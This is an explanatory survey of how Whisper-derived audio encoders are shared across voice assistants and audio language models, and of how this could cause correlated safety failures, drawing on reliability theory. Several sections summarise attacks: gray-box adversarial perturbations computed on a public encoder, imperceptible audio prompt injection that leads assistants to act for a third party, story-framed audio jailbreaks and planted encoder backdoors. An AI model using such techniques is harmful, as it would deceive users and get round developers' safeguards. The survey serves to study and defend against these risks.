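# Shared audio encoders and correlated safety failures in multimodal AI systems

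## What audio encoders do and how one flaw could reach many systems

An audio encoder is the part of an AI system that turns sound into a sequence of numerical vectors, which the rest of the system processes. Most chatbots and voice assistants that accept speech contain one. Training an encoder from scratch takes a lot of recorded speech and computing power, so many developers start from one that someone else has trained and published. The usual choice is a version of Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in 2022.

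When different companies build products on the same audio encoder, a flaw in the encoder could make several of those products fail on the same recording. Engineers call the failure of several systems from a shared cause a common-mode failure. How likely this is depends on where the encoder sits in each product and how each company modifies it.

### From waveform to answer

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input, usually through an audio encoder. *Voxtral* (2025), a paper by engineers at the French company Mistral AI, describes two such models built on Whisper's encoder and sets out, with numbers, the whole path that sound takes through them. Suppose a user takes three seconds to ask one of these models when the pharmacy closes.

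The microphone delivers a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, which was designed for 16,000 readings a second and pieces of exactly 30 seconds. Voxtral keeps this format and pads every recording to the next multiple of 30 seconds, so the short question becomes 480,000 readings, most of them silence. A fixed formula then converts the readings into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid that records how strong each band of pitch is at each moment, on a logarithmic scale. The bands are spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new column starts every 10, which gives 3,000 columns of 128 bands each.

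The encoder takes the grid, halves the number of time steps, and passes the result through a stack of layers where each moment can use information from every other moment in the 30 seconds. It outputs 1,500 vectors, 50 for each second. In Whisper, a second network called the decoder turns these vectors into text. Voxtral replaces the decoder with a language model and connects it to the encoder through an adapter, a small trained layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Voxtral's adapter also shortens the sequence by a factor of four, to 375 vectors, because half an hour of speech would otherwise fill 90,000 positions in the language model's input. The language model receives the shortened sequence along with any written text and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

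Alibaba's engineers write the same path as a formula in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026). With x for the recording, E for the encoder and A for the adapter, the language model receives

H = A(E(x))

and picks each token yₜ according to the probability p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, H, q, c), where q is the instruction and c is any accompanying text. The recording enters the second expression only through H. If two recordings produce the same E(x), everything downstream treats them identically, and no safety training in the language model can tell them apart. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, build their attack on this property of the design.

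The adapter offers little protection because it can be very simple. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) connected a small Whisper encoder to Google's language model Gemma with a single matrix, and trained only that matrix. On clean read speech, the combination had a word error rate of 2.98%, compared with 4.05% for Whisper's own decoder. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. The comparison favors the matrix, which was trained on recordings from the same collection. A matrix can suppress some directions in the encoder's output, but it cannot identify a suspicious passage and reinterpret it.

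### Three designs and the older pipeline

Voxtral uses the continuous-feature design, in which the encoder's vectors pass through the adapter at full precision. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 audio language models by design. Nine use continuous features, three use discrete tokens and one mixes both.

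A discrete-token system compares each encoder vector eₜ with a fixed list of reference vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, called a codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

zₜ = the k for which ‖eₜ − cₖ‖ is smallest.

The numbers act as extra words in the language model's vocabulary, so the system needs no adapter. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a spoken chatbot that reduces speech to 12.5 tokens, or 175 bits, a second. Each token therefore carries 14 bits, enough to distinguish 16,384 kinds of sound. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) presents the choice as one between compact tokens and more precise continuous features, which keep fine detail of timing and tone that the rounding discards.

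A system that rounds audio features into discrete tokens still depends on its encoder. *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) points out that the tokens inherit the biases and information content of the underlying features, which often come from Whisper. Zeng and colleagues placed the rounding step in the middle of Whisper's encoder, while the tokenizer in *LongCat-Next* (2026) runs a Whisper encoder first and then rounds its output. In both arrangements, a disturbance too small to move a vector to a different codebook entry leaves the token unchanged, but a somewhat larger one changes it.

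Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixed system. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes adding together two streams of input, discrete tokens from the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer and continuous features from a Whisper encoder. The tokenizer is itself a modified Whisper, so both streams derive from the same model, and the second adds less variety than a diagram of the system would suggest. The labels are also unsettled, since *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi-Audio as a discrete system.

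All three designs differ from the older cascade, in which a speech recognizer writes a transcript and a text-only language model then reads it. He, Qi and colleagues argue in *Cascaded to End-to-End* that moving away from cascades raises new safety questions, because the newer models also take in the speaker's emotion, apparent age and gender. Cascades are easy to build, but *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) notes that errors in the transcript carry forward and every extra step adds delay. Cascades remain common in business, but Chen and colleagues tested commercial agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft that take audio directly, so *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) is too strong in claiming that all production voice agents are cascades.

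A cascade that transcribes speech with Whisper contains Whisper's encoder, so it can share an encoder with an audio language model. In a cascade, though, a flaw in the encoder can affect the answer only by producing wrong words in the transcript, which a filter or a person can inspect.

Some audio language models behave almost as though they transcribed speech first, as cascades do. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio language models with cascades that paired Whisper with the same underlying language model. It measured answer-by-answer agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade at 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic, while Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio reached only 0.54 with its own on judging whether a film review was favorable. Evidence from cascades therefore applies more to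 the models that behave like them than to others.

### Degrees of reuse

To say that two products "use Whisper" can mean several things, and the differences matter for whether a flaw carries over.

Systems are most closely tied when they share the same frozen encoder weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a model computes, and an encoder is frozen when developers reuse it without changing its weights. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) joins a frozen Whisper-large-v3 encoder to a frozen language model and trains only the part between them. Any other system with the same frozen encoder computes the same vectors from the same spectrogram.

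More often the adopter fine-tunes the copied weights, training them further on its own data. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started as Whisper-large-v3, according to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024). An encoder may also be frozen for only part of training. The Kimi team kept the Whisper part of its model fixed for about the first 20% of the pretraining data, then trained it jointly with the rest. Mistral AI froze Voxtral's encoder during a first pass that trained only the adapter.

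A third degree is an encoder or tokenizer derived from another and then offered as a separate component. The makers of the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer started with Whisper-large-v3, added the codebook, changed the layers to process speech as it arrives, and retrained the result. Kimi-Audio then adopted this tokenizer. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes another descendant, a Whisper encoder retrained on a wider range of sounds so that other developers can build on it. Its selling point is that it needs a fraction of the computing power of an encoder trained from scratch. Derived components make ancestry hard to see, because a developer may adopt one without handling a file with Whisper's name on it.

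The link between encoders is loosest when a developer trains a new one on similar data. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba replaced Whisper with an encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, 80% of it Chinese and English speech with machine-written transcripts. The new encoder still receives a 128-band spectrogram computed from audio sampled 16,000 times a second, with the same window and step as Whisper's. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, released in October 2026, also has a new encoder, but Whisper-large-v3 was among the recognizers that produced its training transcripts. Radford and colleagues had tried to keep machine-written transcripts out of Whisper's own training data. Through such transcripts, Whisper's habitual mistakes can now pass into models that contain none of its weights, though there is less reason to expect those models to inherit the exact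 numerical weaknesses that an attacker exploits.

### Perturbations, transfer and what an attacker knows

A perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. With sound, the attacker adds a faint second waveform to a recording. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 that such a change could make a speech recognizer write out a phrase the attacker chose. Ziv and colleagues trace the research from that result to universal perturbations. These work on many different recordings, so the attacker can prepare one before knowing what the victim will say.

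An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and also works against another. Transfer is different from universality, which means that a perturbation works across recordings. A universal perturbation may still fail on every model but one, so transfer is the property that matters for common-mode failure.

How much an attacker must rely on transfer depends on what they know about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has all of the target's weights and can compute an attack through the encoder and language model together. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of the weights and must either probe the product with trial recordings or develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of the target.

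Published encoders make gray-box attacks possible against closed products. A company may keep its language model, safety training and hidden instructions secret but build on a frozen public encoder. An attacker can then download that encoder and work out exactly how a change in the waveform alters its output. The attacker does this without using the company's servers, so the company sees no failed attempts. The attacker knows only a small fraction of the system's parameters, but all the sound passes through that fraction. In the larger Voxtral model, the encoder holds 640 million of 24.3 billion parameters, under 3%.

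Ziv and colleagues designed an encoder-only attack on this basis. It tries to make the encoder's output resemble the output for a different sentence, so that the language model responds as if someone had spoken that sentence. They tested it only on Qwen2-Audio, so their claim that the risk extends to other products with the same encoder rests on the design and still needs to be tested. Chen and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker because many companies publish their models or release close variants of their commercial ones. An attack that transfers from a published variant to the product may exploit the encoder, the language model or both, so its success alone does not show that the encoder is at fault.

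Fine-tuning makes an attack harder. Once a company has trained its copy of the encoder further, the public version only approximates it, so an attack computed on the public version has to transfer to the fine-tuned one.

### Mishearing, hidden commands and unsafe answers

The mildest failure is mishearing, where the system responds to words nobody said or misses some that were said. Noise or an unfamiliar accent can cause this, even without an attacker.

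In the second kind, the system obeys a hidden command. Chen and colleagues describe a third party who tampers with a recording that the user then plays to an assistant, such as a meeting to summarize or a song to identify. The user hears nothing odd, but the assistant follows an instruction the user never gave. Its response may not break any content rule. Sending an email, for example, is a permitted action, but it is harmful here because the third party asked for it and the user did not.

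The third kind is answering a request that the system should refuse. Deliberately causing this is called a jailbreak, and the attacker is usually the user. This failure can occur even when the encoder represents every word correctly. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) read unmanipulated harmful requests aloud to ten models and got unsafe answers 7.1% of the time on average. Putting the requests inside a story raised the rate to 37.6%.

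Only some mishearings are safety failures. When Billa replaced a large Whisper model with a small, less accurate one in front of the same language model, the two cascades still agreed at 0.93 to 0.98 on tasks that depend on the words alone. Most of the extra transcription errors made no important difference. In one quiz question, both Ultravox and its matching cascade misheard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and gave the same wrong city. This shared failure was harmless, but a similar error in a drug name, or a "not" dropped from an instruction, could injure somebody. Errors that fall mainly on speakers with one accent raise a question of fairness, which Aloufi and colleagues distinguish from safety (refusing harmful requests) and security (resisting deliberate interference). Word error rate does not show whether an error is harmless or dangerous, or whether it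 is a matter of fairness, safety or security.

### Five links from one flaw to many failures

A flaw in a shared encoder can cause a common-mode safety failure only if five conditions all hold. If any of them does not, systems may still fail, but separately or for another reason.

1. The systems share an encoder, or one has a descendant of the other's. Companies do not always disclose this, and a derived tokenizer can hide it.

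2. The flaw lies in that encoder. Two systems can make the same mistake because they share a language model: when Ultravox and its matching cascade both misfiled a news story, Billa found that they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, and that in 81% of these joint errors the transcription was correct. The fault may also lie earlier, in the spectrogram formula that old and new encoders alike depend on. Where it does lie in the encoder, it may be an accident of training or a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone planted during training and can set off with a chosen signal.

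3. The flaw survives the adopter's training. With a frozen encoder it survives by definition. Fine-tuning, a codebook or a change to the layers might remove it, shift it slightly or leave it alone, and only a test on the finished encoder can settle which.

4. The distorted output leads to unsafe behavior. The language model has to act on the error, and it must be in a position to do damage. A model that can send email or download files offers more to an attacker than one that only produces text.

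5. The same input works on many systems. Products with identical encoders still differ in their adapters, language models and hidden instructions. If an attacker has to compute a new recording for each one, the shared encoder makes every further attack cheaper, but no single recording brings them all down.

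## Theory: how a shared component changes the chance of failing together

If a flaw in a shared encoder meets all five conditions, how much more often will the systems that use the encoder fail together than systems with nothing in common? Engineers have studied this kind of question since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear plants and aircraft, and much of what they learned applies to speech systems.

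### Failures with a shared cause

A plant may have two pressure sensors so that one can fail harmlessly. The spare is no help if both sensors draw on the same pipe and the pipe clogs. In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model to put a number on such cases. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university course slides, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. (Common cause failure is another name engineers use for failures of this kind.) The model splits each component's failure rate λ into two parts:

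λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction of a component's failures that have a cause shared with the other components, so βλ covers those failures and (1 − β)λ covers failures of that component alone.

Now take five voice assistants that each fail on one recording in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail on the same recording with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. Suppose instead that β is 0.3. A shared cause then makes all five fail on 3% of recordings. On the other 97%, each assistant fails independently with probability 0.072, which brings its total back to 0.1. The chance that all five fail is

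0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072⁵ ≈ 0.03,

about 3,000 times the figure for independent assistants. Other values of β give the following results.

| β | Average number of failures per recording | At least one assistant fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 40.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 38.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 3.0% |

The five assistants together average half a failure per recording in every row. A company that tests only its own assistant will measure a 10% failure rate whatever β is, so it cannot detect the shared cause this way. Sharing an encoder makes it more likely that all five assistants get a recording right, but it harms anyone who relies on a second assistant to catch the first one's mistakes.

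A β of 0.3 is high by engineering standards. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, produces values between 0.005 and 0.1. An older checklist by Humphreys grades equipment on eight criteria and gives 0.30 only to equipment with the worst grade on all eight. One criterion, similarity between components, accounts for just 0.035 of that 0.30. These scores are expert judgments about industrial equipment, and an encoder that processes every sound a product receives may deserve a much higher one. The exact value matters less than one might think, since even a β of 0.01 makes a joint failure of all five about 100 times as likely, as the table shows.

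Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, which is the property several components share that exposes them all to that cause. When products share an audio encoder, the root cause is a flaw in the encoder and the coupling factor is its reuse. Repairing the flaw makes every product more reliable. Switching some products to other encoders may leave each as unreliable as before, but they will fail on different recordings.

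The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, so adding a sixth assistant with the same encoder leaves the chance of total failure at 3%. But if only three of the five assistants share the encoder and the other two fail independently, the chance that all five fail drops to about 0.03%. The all-or-nothing assumption is too pessimistic for encoders that companies have fine-tuned, because further training may remove the flaw from some copies.

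### Hard inputs make separate systems fail together

The model also underestimates the chance of failing together because it treats every failure without a shared cause as independent, even though some recordings are harder than others. Almost any speech system will do worse on a sentence mumbled beside a busy road than on a news bulletin.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed how this affects joint failures. They wrote for NASA about flight control, where designers hoped to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. Their argument applies to any systems built separately for the same task.

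Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a system picked at random from all those developers might build would fail on x. The overall failure rate p is the average of θ over the inputs that users send:

p = E[θ(X)].

Now pick two systems at random. For a given input x they fail independently, because nothing connects the two choices, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

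P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Here that means Var(θ) = E[θ(X)²] − p², and rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². Separately built systems fail together at least that often. Their joint failure probability is p² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, where difficulty is the chance that a system fails on a given input, and a variance is never negative. The joint probability equals p² only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one system's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other system more likely to fail on it too.

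To see the size of the effect, suppose that 90% of recordings are clear, with a difficulty of 0.02, and 10% are difficult, with a difficulty of 0.82. The overall failure rate is again 0.1. Two systems fail together with probability

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068,

nearly seven times the 0.01 that independence predicts. If one system has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 68%.

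For five such systems, the chance that all fail is about 0.037. That is higher than the 0.03 from the beta-factor example, even though these systems share no component. Difficult recordings alone can produce a high rate of joint failure, so a high rate is weak evidence of a shared encoder.

Assuming independence underestimates the chance of joint failure by more when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A random program fails with probability 0.0058, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.0000336. The true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment confirmed that separately written programs fail together more often than they would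 if their failures were independent.

Voting among systems is less effective for the same reason. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for programs that fail on an average of two in 10,000 inputs, assuming that up to a tenth of all programs fail on a few of those inputs. A majority vote of five programs cut failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. When more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

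Difficulty depends on how developers build their systems as well as on the input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller in which two systems come from different design methods, A and B, with different difficulty functions:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one does well where the other does badly. When it is negative, two systems fail together less often than independent ones would.

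Suppose half of all recordings have an unfamiliar accent and the other half have background noise. Systems of type A fail on 10% of the accented recordings and 2% of the noisy ones, and systems of type B have these rates reversed. Two systems of type A both fail on 0.52% of recordings, while a type A and a type B system both fail on 0.2%. If the two systems' failures were independent across all recordings, both would fail on 0.36%.

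Pairing different designs can make joint failure more likely if one is much worse than the other. If B is instead a design that fails on 60% of noisy recordings and 8% of accented ones, its weaknesses still differ from A's, but the pair fails jointly on 1% of recordings, nearly twice the rate for two systems of type A. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software projects, where a manager who picks an unusual method for the sake of diversity can end up with a less reliable pair.

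Applying these formulas to speech would require an estimate of θ. In principle, a researcher could get one by running many systems on the same recordings and counting how many fail on each recording. But if most of the systems contain relatives of Whisper, they are not a random sample of separately built systems, and a weakness specific to Whisper will look like difficulty in the recording.

### What a shared encoder adds

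Eckhardt and Lee's derivation relies on systems failing independently once the input is fixed. A shared encoder breaks this condition. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider several models fine-tuned from one pretrained component.

Let B be the encoder and q(x, B) the probability that a system built on B fails on input x. Averaging q(x, B) over all the encoders that developers might have trained gives the difficulty θ(x). Two systems with separately trained encoders both fail on x with probability θ(x)². If the two systems share an encoder, the probability is the average of q(x, B)², and by the same algebra as before this equals θ(x)² plus the variance of q(x, B) across encoders. Averaging over inputs gives

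P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ) + E_X[Var_B(q(X, B))].

The term Var(θ) comes from hard inputs and is present whether or not the systems share an encoder. The last term is the shared encoder's contribution. It is large if some encoders handle a given recording well and others badly, because the result then depends on which encoder the companies adopted, and it is zero if all encoders would do equally well on each recording.

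An example shows how the last term works. Suppose that one encoder in ten has a blind spot for a certain dialect. Systems with that encoder fail on 90% of recordings in the dialect and all others fail on 10%, which makes the difficulty of such a recording 0.18. Five systems with separately trained encoders all fail with probability 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002. If the five share one encoder, the probability is

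0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.059,

about 300 times as high. Nearly all of the risk comes from the one chance in ten that the companies have adopted the encoder with the blind spot.

This comparison assumes that companies pick an encoder at random, which they do not. If they have good reason to believe that the popular encoder lacks the blind spot, sharing it is safer than having each company train its own. Without the blind spot, all five fail with probability 0.00001. The case for using different encoders is therefore strongest for flaws that nobody can test for in advance.

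The formula also suggests looking for an encoder's contribution by comparing joint failures among systems that share an encoder with joint failures among systems that use different encoders. Testing both groups on the same recordings removes most of the effect of difficulty. The groups should also be about equally accurate and have equally varied language models, because differences in either would distort the result.

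### Whether more training can undo the correlation

Cohen and colleagues also asked when extra training can stop several models from failing together, and found that the answer depends on where the errors come from. They studied learners that sort inputs into two classes and measured the probability that all k models produced from one dataset misclassify the same input.

Some errors come from the data. If a group of speakers makes up a small fraction r of the population, a training set of 1/r examples will contain one of them on average. But it may contain none, and then every model trained on it lacks the information needed to treat that group correctly. With t times as much data, the probability of missing the group entirely falls to roughly e⁻ᵗ. Reducing that probability to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much.

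Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, reducing the joint error on some input to γ requires the amount of data to grow in proportion to log(1/γ), whatever the learning algorithm. Training more models on the same data does not reduce the amount of data required.

Other errors come from the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the weights. Here a fresh run on the same data may well get the input right. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated runs help if the learner is pointwise replicable, which means that two runs with the same random choices but different datasets nearly always agree on any given input. Let q be the probability that a single run fails on the input, and ρ the maximum probability of disagreement between two such runs. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, k fresh runs all fail with probability at most

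(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five runs, the bound is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Surprisingly, stability leads to diverse errors. If a learner hardly changes with the dataset it receives, its remaining errors must depend on the random choices, which differ from run to run.

Replicability takes a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that anyone who does not need it for other reasons use the simpler method of training each model on separate data. The joint error then falls to qᵏ. They also interpret an earlier result as showing that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can have a lower joint error than the guarantee for one model trained on all of it and used twice, so two somewhat weaker models may be safer for critical uses than two copies of a stronger one.

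For shared pretrained components, they conclude that repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot in the component. A company that adopts Whisper and trains its adapter five times with different random starts should not expect five independent chances of understanding a dialect that the encoder handles badly. Fine-tuning the encoder on new recordings of the dialect can help because it supplies the missing information. The proofs cover two-way classification, and most assume that the learner can choose from a set of rules that includes a perfect one. The numbers therefore do not apply to a system that writes free text from speech, though the distinction between missing data and unlucky training runs probably does.

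### Why each company's best choice can hurt the group

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that choices that are good for each firm can still be bad for the group, so companies may share a component even when sharing is risky. In the paper's example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm sold to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

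Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the outcome by the total quality of the two people hired. They prove that, whatever the accuracy of the human evaluators, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off than if both had kept their evaluators. The proof requires two conditions:

- Between two equally accurate rankings, the firm that hires second does better with one that is independent of its rival's. A fresh ranking may correct a mistake in the first, while a copy repeats it.
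- The firm that hires second does better if its rival is less accurate, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

When the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own evaluator, because an independent evaluation is worth more than a copy of equal accuracy. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good for the firm. It then gains nothing from using the algorithm but suffers from having a more accurate rival, so both firms would be better off if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, even though both would still be better off with human evaluators.

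This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can slow everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it. The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, total quality was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another with three firms, each firm's result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also does not always occur. A shared ranking does no harm under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors. Under another model, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

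Some of this applies to speech systems. Developers have a similar reason to adopt a common component, since a published encoder costs less and is more accurate than one most of them could train alone. No single developer bears all the harm from making systems across the market more alike.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes rivalry, since two firms cannot hire the same person, but two assistants can both transcribe the same sentence correctly. If a shared encoder makes every assistant more accurate, the total number of errors falls, so the theorem does not show that shared encoders reduce the average quality of speech recognition. Their model also assumes that the shared algorithm gives every user identical output, which fits a frozen encoder better than a fine-tuned one.

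For speech, a company's interests conflict with the group's when joint failures do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose a shared encoder reduces each of the five assistants' failure rates from 0.1 to 0.08, with a β of 0.3. Every company gains, and the average number of failures per recording drops from 0.5 to 0.4, but the chance that all five fail rises from 0.00001 to about 0.024. A caller who tries a second assistant after the first misunderstands is more likely to be misunderstood again than if the encoders were separate, and no company can detect this from its own error rate.

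### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

All the results so far are averages over the inputs that users happen to send. Deliberate attacks need a different measure because the attacker chooses the input. A flaw that ordinary speech triggers once in a billion recordings adds almost nothing to β, yet an attacker who finds it may be able to trigger it every time.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose counting how many different attacks it takes to break a group of models. A real attacker can prepare a few attacks that together cover most of the market, and two common measures don't capture this. The success rate of attacks on individual models assumes a new attack for every model, while the transfer rate assumes one attack for all of them.

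Take a group of M models and one input x, such as a harmful request that the models should refuse. The attacker may alter x within fixed limits. Each altered version x′ breaks some set of models, C(x′), meaning that their answers to x′ are unsafe. Systemic adversarial robustness, at a chosen share s of the group, is

(1/M) × the smallest number of altered inputs whose sets C(x′) together contain at least sM models.

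A low value means that a few attacks are enough. This is a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets from an overlapping collection that together contain everything required.

In a hypothetical group of five speech systems, systems 1, 2 and 3 use the same encoder, while 4 and 5 each have their own. The example assumes that one altered recording breaks all three systems with the shared encoder, and that 4 and 5 each need a separate recording. The table compares this group with five systems that share no components and so need one recording each.

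| Share of the five systems to break | Three share an encoder | All encoders differ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 attack, robustness 0.2 | 3 attacks, robustness 0.6 |
| 80% | 2 attacks, robustness 0.4 | 4 attacks, robustness 0.8 |
| 100% | 3 attacks, robustness 0.6 | 5 attacks, robustness 1.0 |

An attacker who can target each system separately breaks all five in either group, so the individual success rate is 100% in both columns. The toy case assumes that one recording breaks all the systems with the shared encoder, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

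Finding the true minimum is impractical for real models because there are too many possible attacks to list, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it with a greedy method. They search for one altered input that breaks as many models as possible, remove the broken models from the group, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken the required share. If a search aimed at all the remaining models breaks none of them, they attack a single model instead.

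The greedy method can use more attacks than necessary because it chooses each attack without considering later choices. Suppose two further attacks exist against the group with the shared encoder, one that breaks systems 1, 2 and 4 and another that breaks 3 and 5. Together these break all five systems. If the method happens to start with the attack on the shared encoder, systems 4 and 5 remain, and no single attack breaks both, so it uses three attacks instead of two.

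Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste. Let τ be the number of models to break, and suppose each search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible attack would break. Then the estimate is at most

1 + (ln τ)/α

times the true minimum. For five systems and perfect searches, that is a factor of 2.6. Nobody can observe α in practice, and a weak search method may miss attacks that exist. The estimate can therefore make a group look safer than it is, but never less safe.

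The measure equals 1 both when every model needs its own attack and when the required share of models cannot be broken at all, so a high value may mean that the models are varied or that they are strong. It applies to one input at a time, so it does not measure universality.

### Experiments with digits and language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small models that recognize handwritten digits. They trained three groups of 20 models. In the least varied group, the models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. In the middle group, they also differed in training data and method. The most varied group had different designs as well. Breaking a given share of the most varied group took clearly more attacks, even when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images.

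They then tested what happens when models learn from a common teacher. A larger network labeled 240,000 images of digits, and 20 varied models trained on those labels. As training went on, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially, but attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. The models had come to share more of their weaknesses, and a company testing only its own model would not have noticed the change.

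The researchers used 100 harmful requests and counted the attacks needed to get unsafe answers from every language model in a group. One group had eight models from five developers, and the other had six, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both groups trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks per request.

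| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The number of attacks needed fell at every step. DeepSeek-R1's answers had the larger effect on the group of eight, and Claude's on the group of six. Even before the shared training, 5.4 attacks were enough for eight models, so some attacks already worked on more than one.

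This evidence is weaker than the result with digits, because the language models also became easier to break individually. In a separate group of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, robustness to individual attacks fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness at a share of 85% fell by 15.0%. If every model gets weaker, any attack will tend to break more of them, even if their weaknesses are no more alike. The larger drop in systemic robustness suggests that individual weakening does not explain the whole decline. But the experiment had no comparison group in which each model had a different teacher, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from sharing a teacher and how much from the extra training.

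Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested no audio models. The closest parallel in speech is an encoder trained on transcripts generated by Whisper. Copying weights links models more closely than training one on another's outputs, so it might reduce the number of attacks further. But an attack on speech systems that share an encoder must still work through different adapters and language models, which the digit experiments did not involve.

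## Supply-chain evidence: which systems contain which encoder

Applying these formulas to real products requires knowing which products share an encoder. Developers identify the encoder in technical reports and model cards for many openly published audio language models, but the encoders in the largest commercial assistants are unknown. Of the 24 systems in the table below, 16 contain Whisper or a model derived from it.

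### Whisper's training and release

Radford and colleagues trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts. Another 117,000 hours covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired non-English speech with an English translation. OpenAI published the code and the weights for models in five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, and said it wanted others to build on them.

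Several versions of the largest size followed. OpenAI trained large-v2 with the same design but 2.5 times as many passes over the data. For large-v3, the training data grew to more than 5 million hours, according to *whisper large v3 turbo*, a model card on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. According to OpenAI's card for large-v3, large-v2 generated the transcripts for about four million of those hours, so Whisper's later versions were trained partly on an earlier one's output. The turbo version has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, which makes it much faster.

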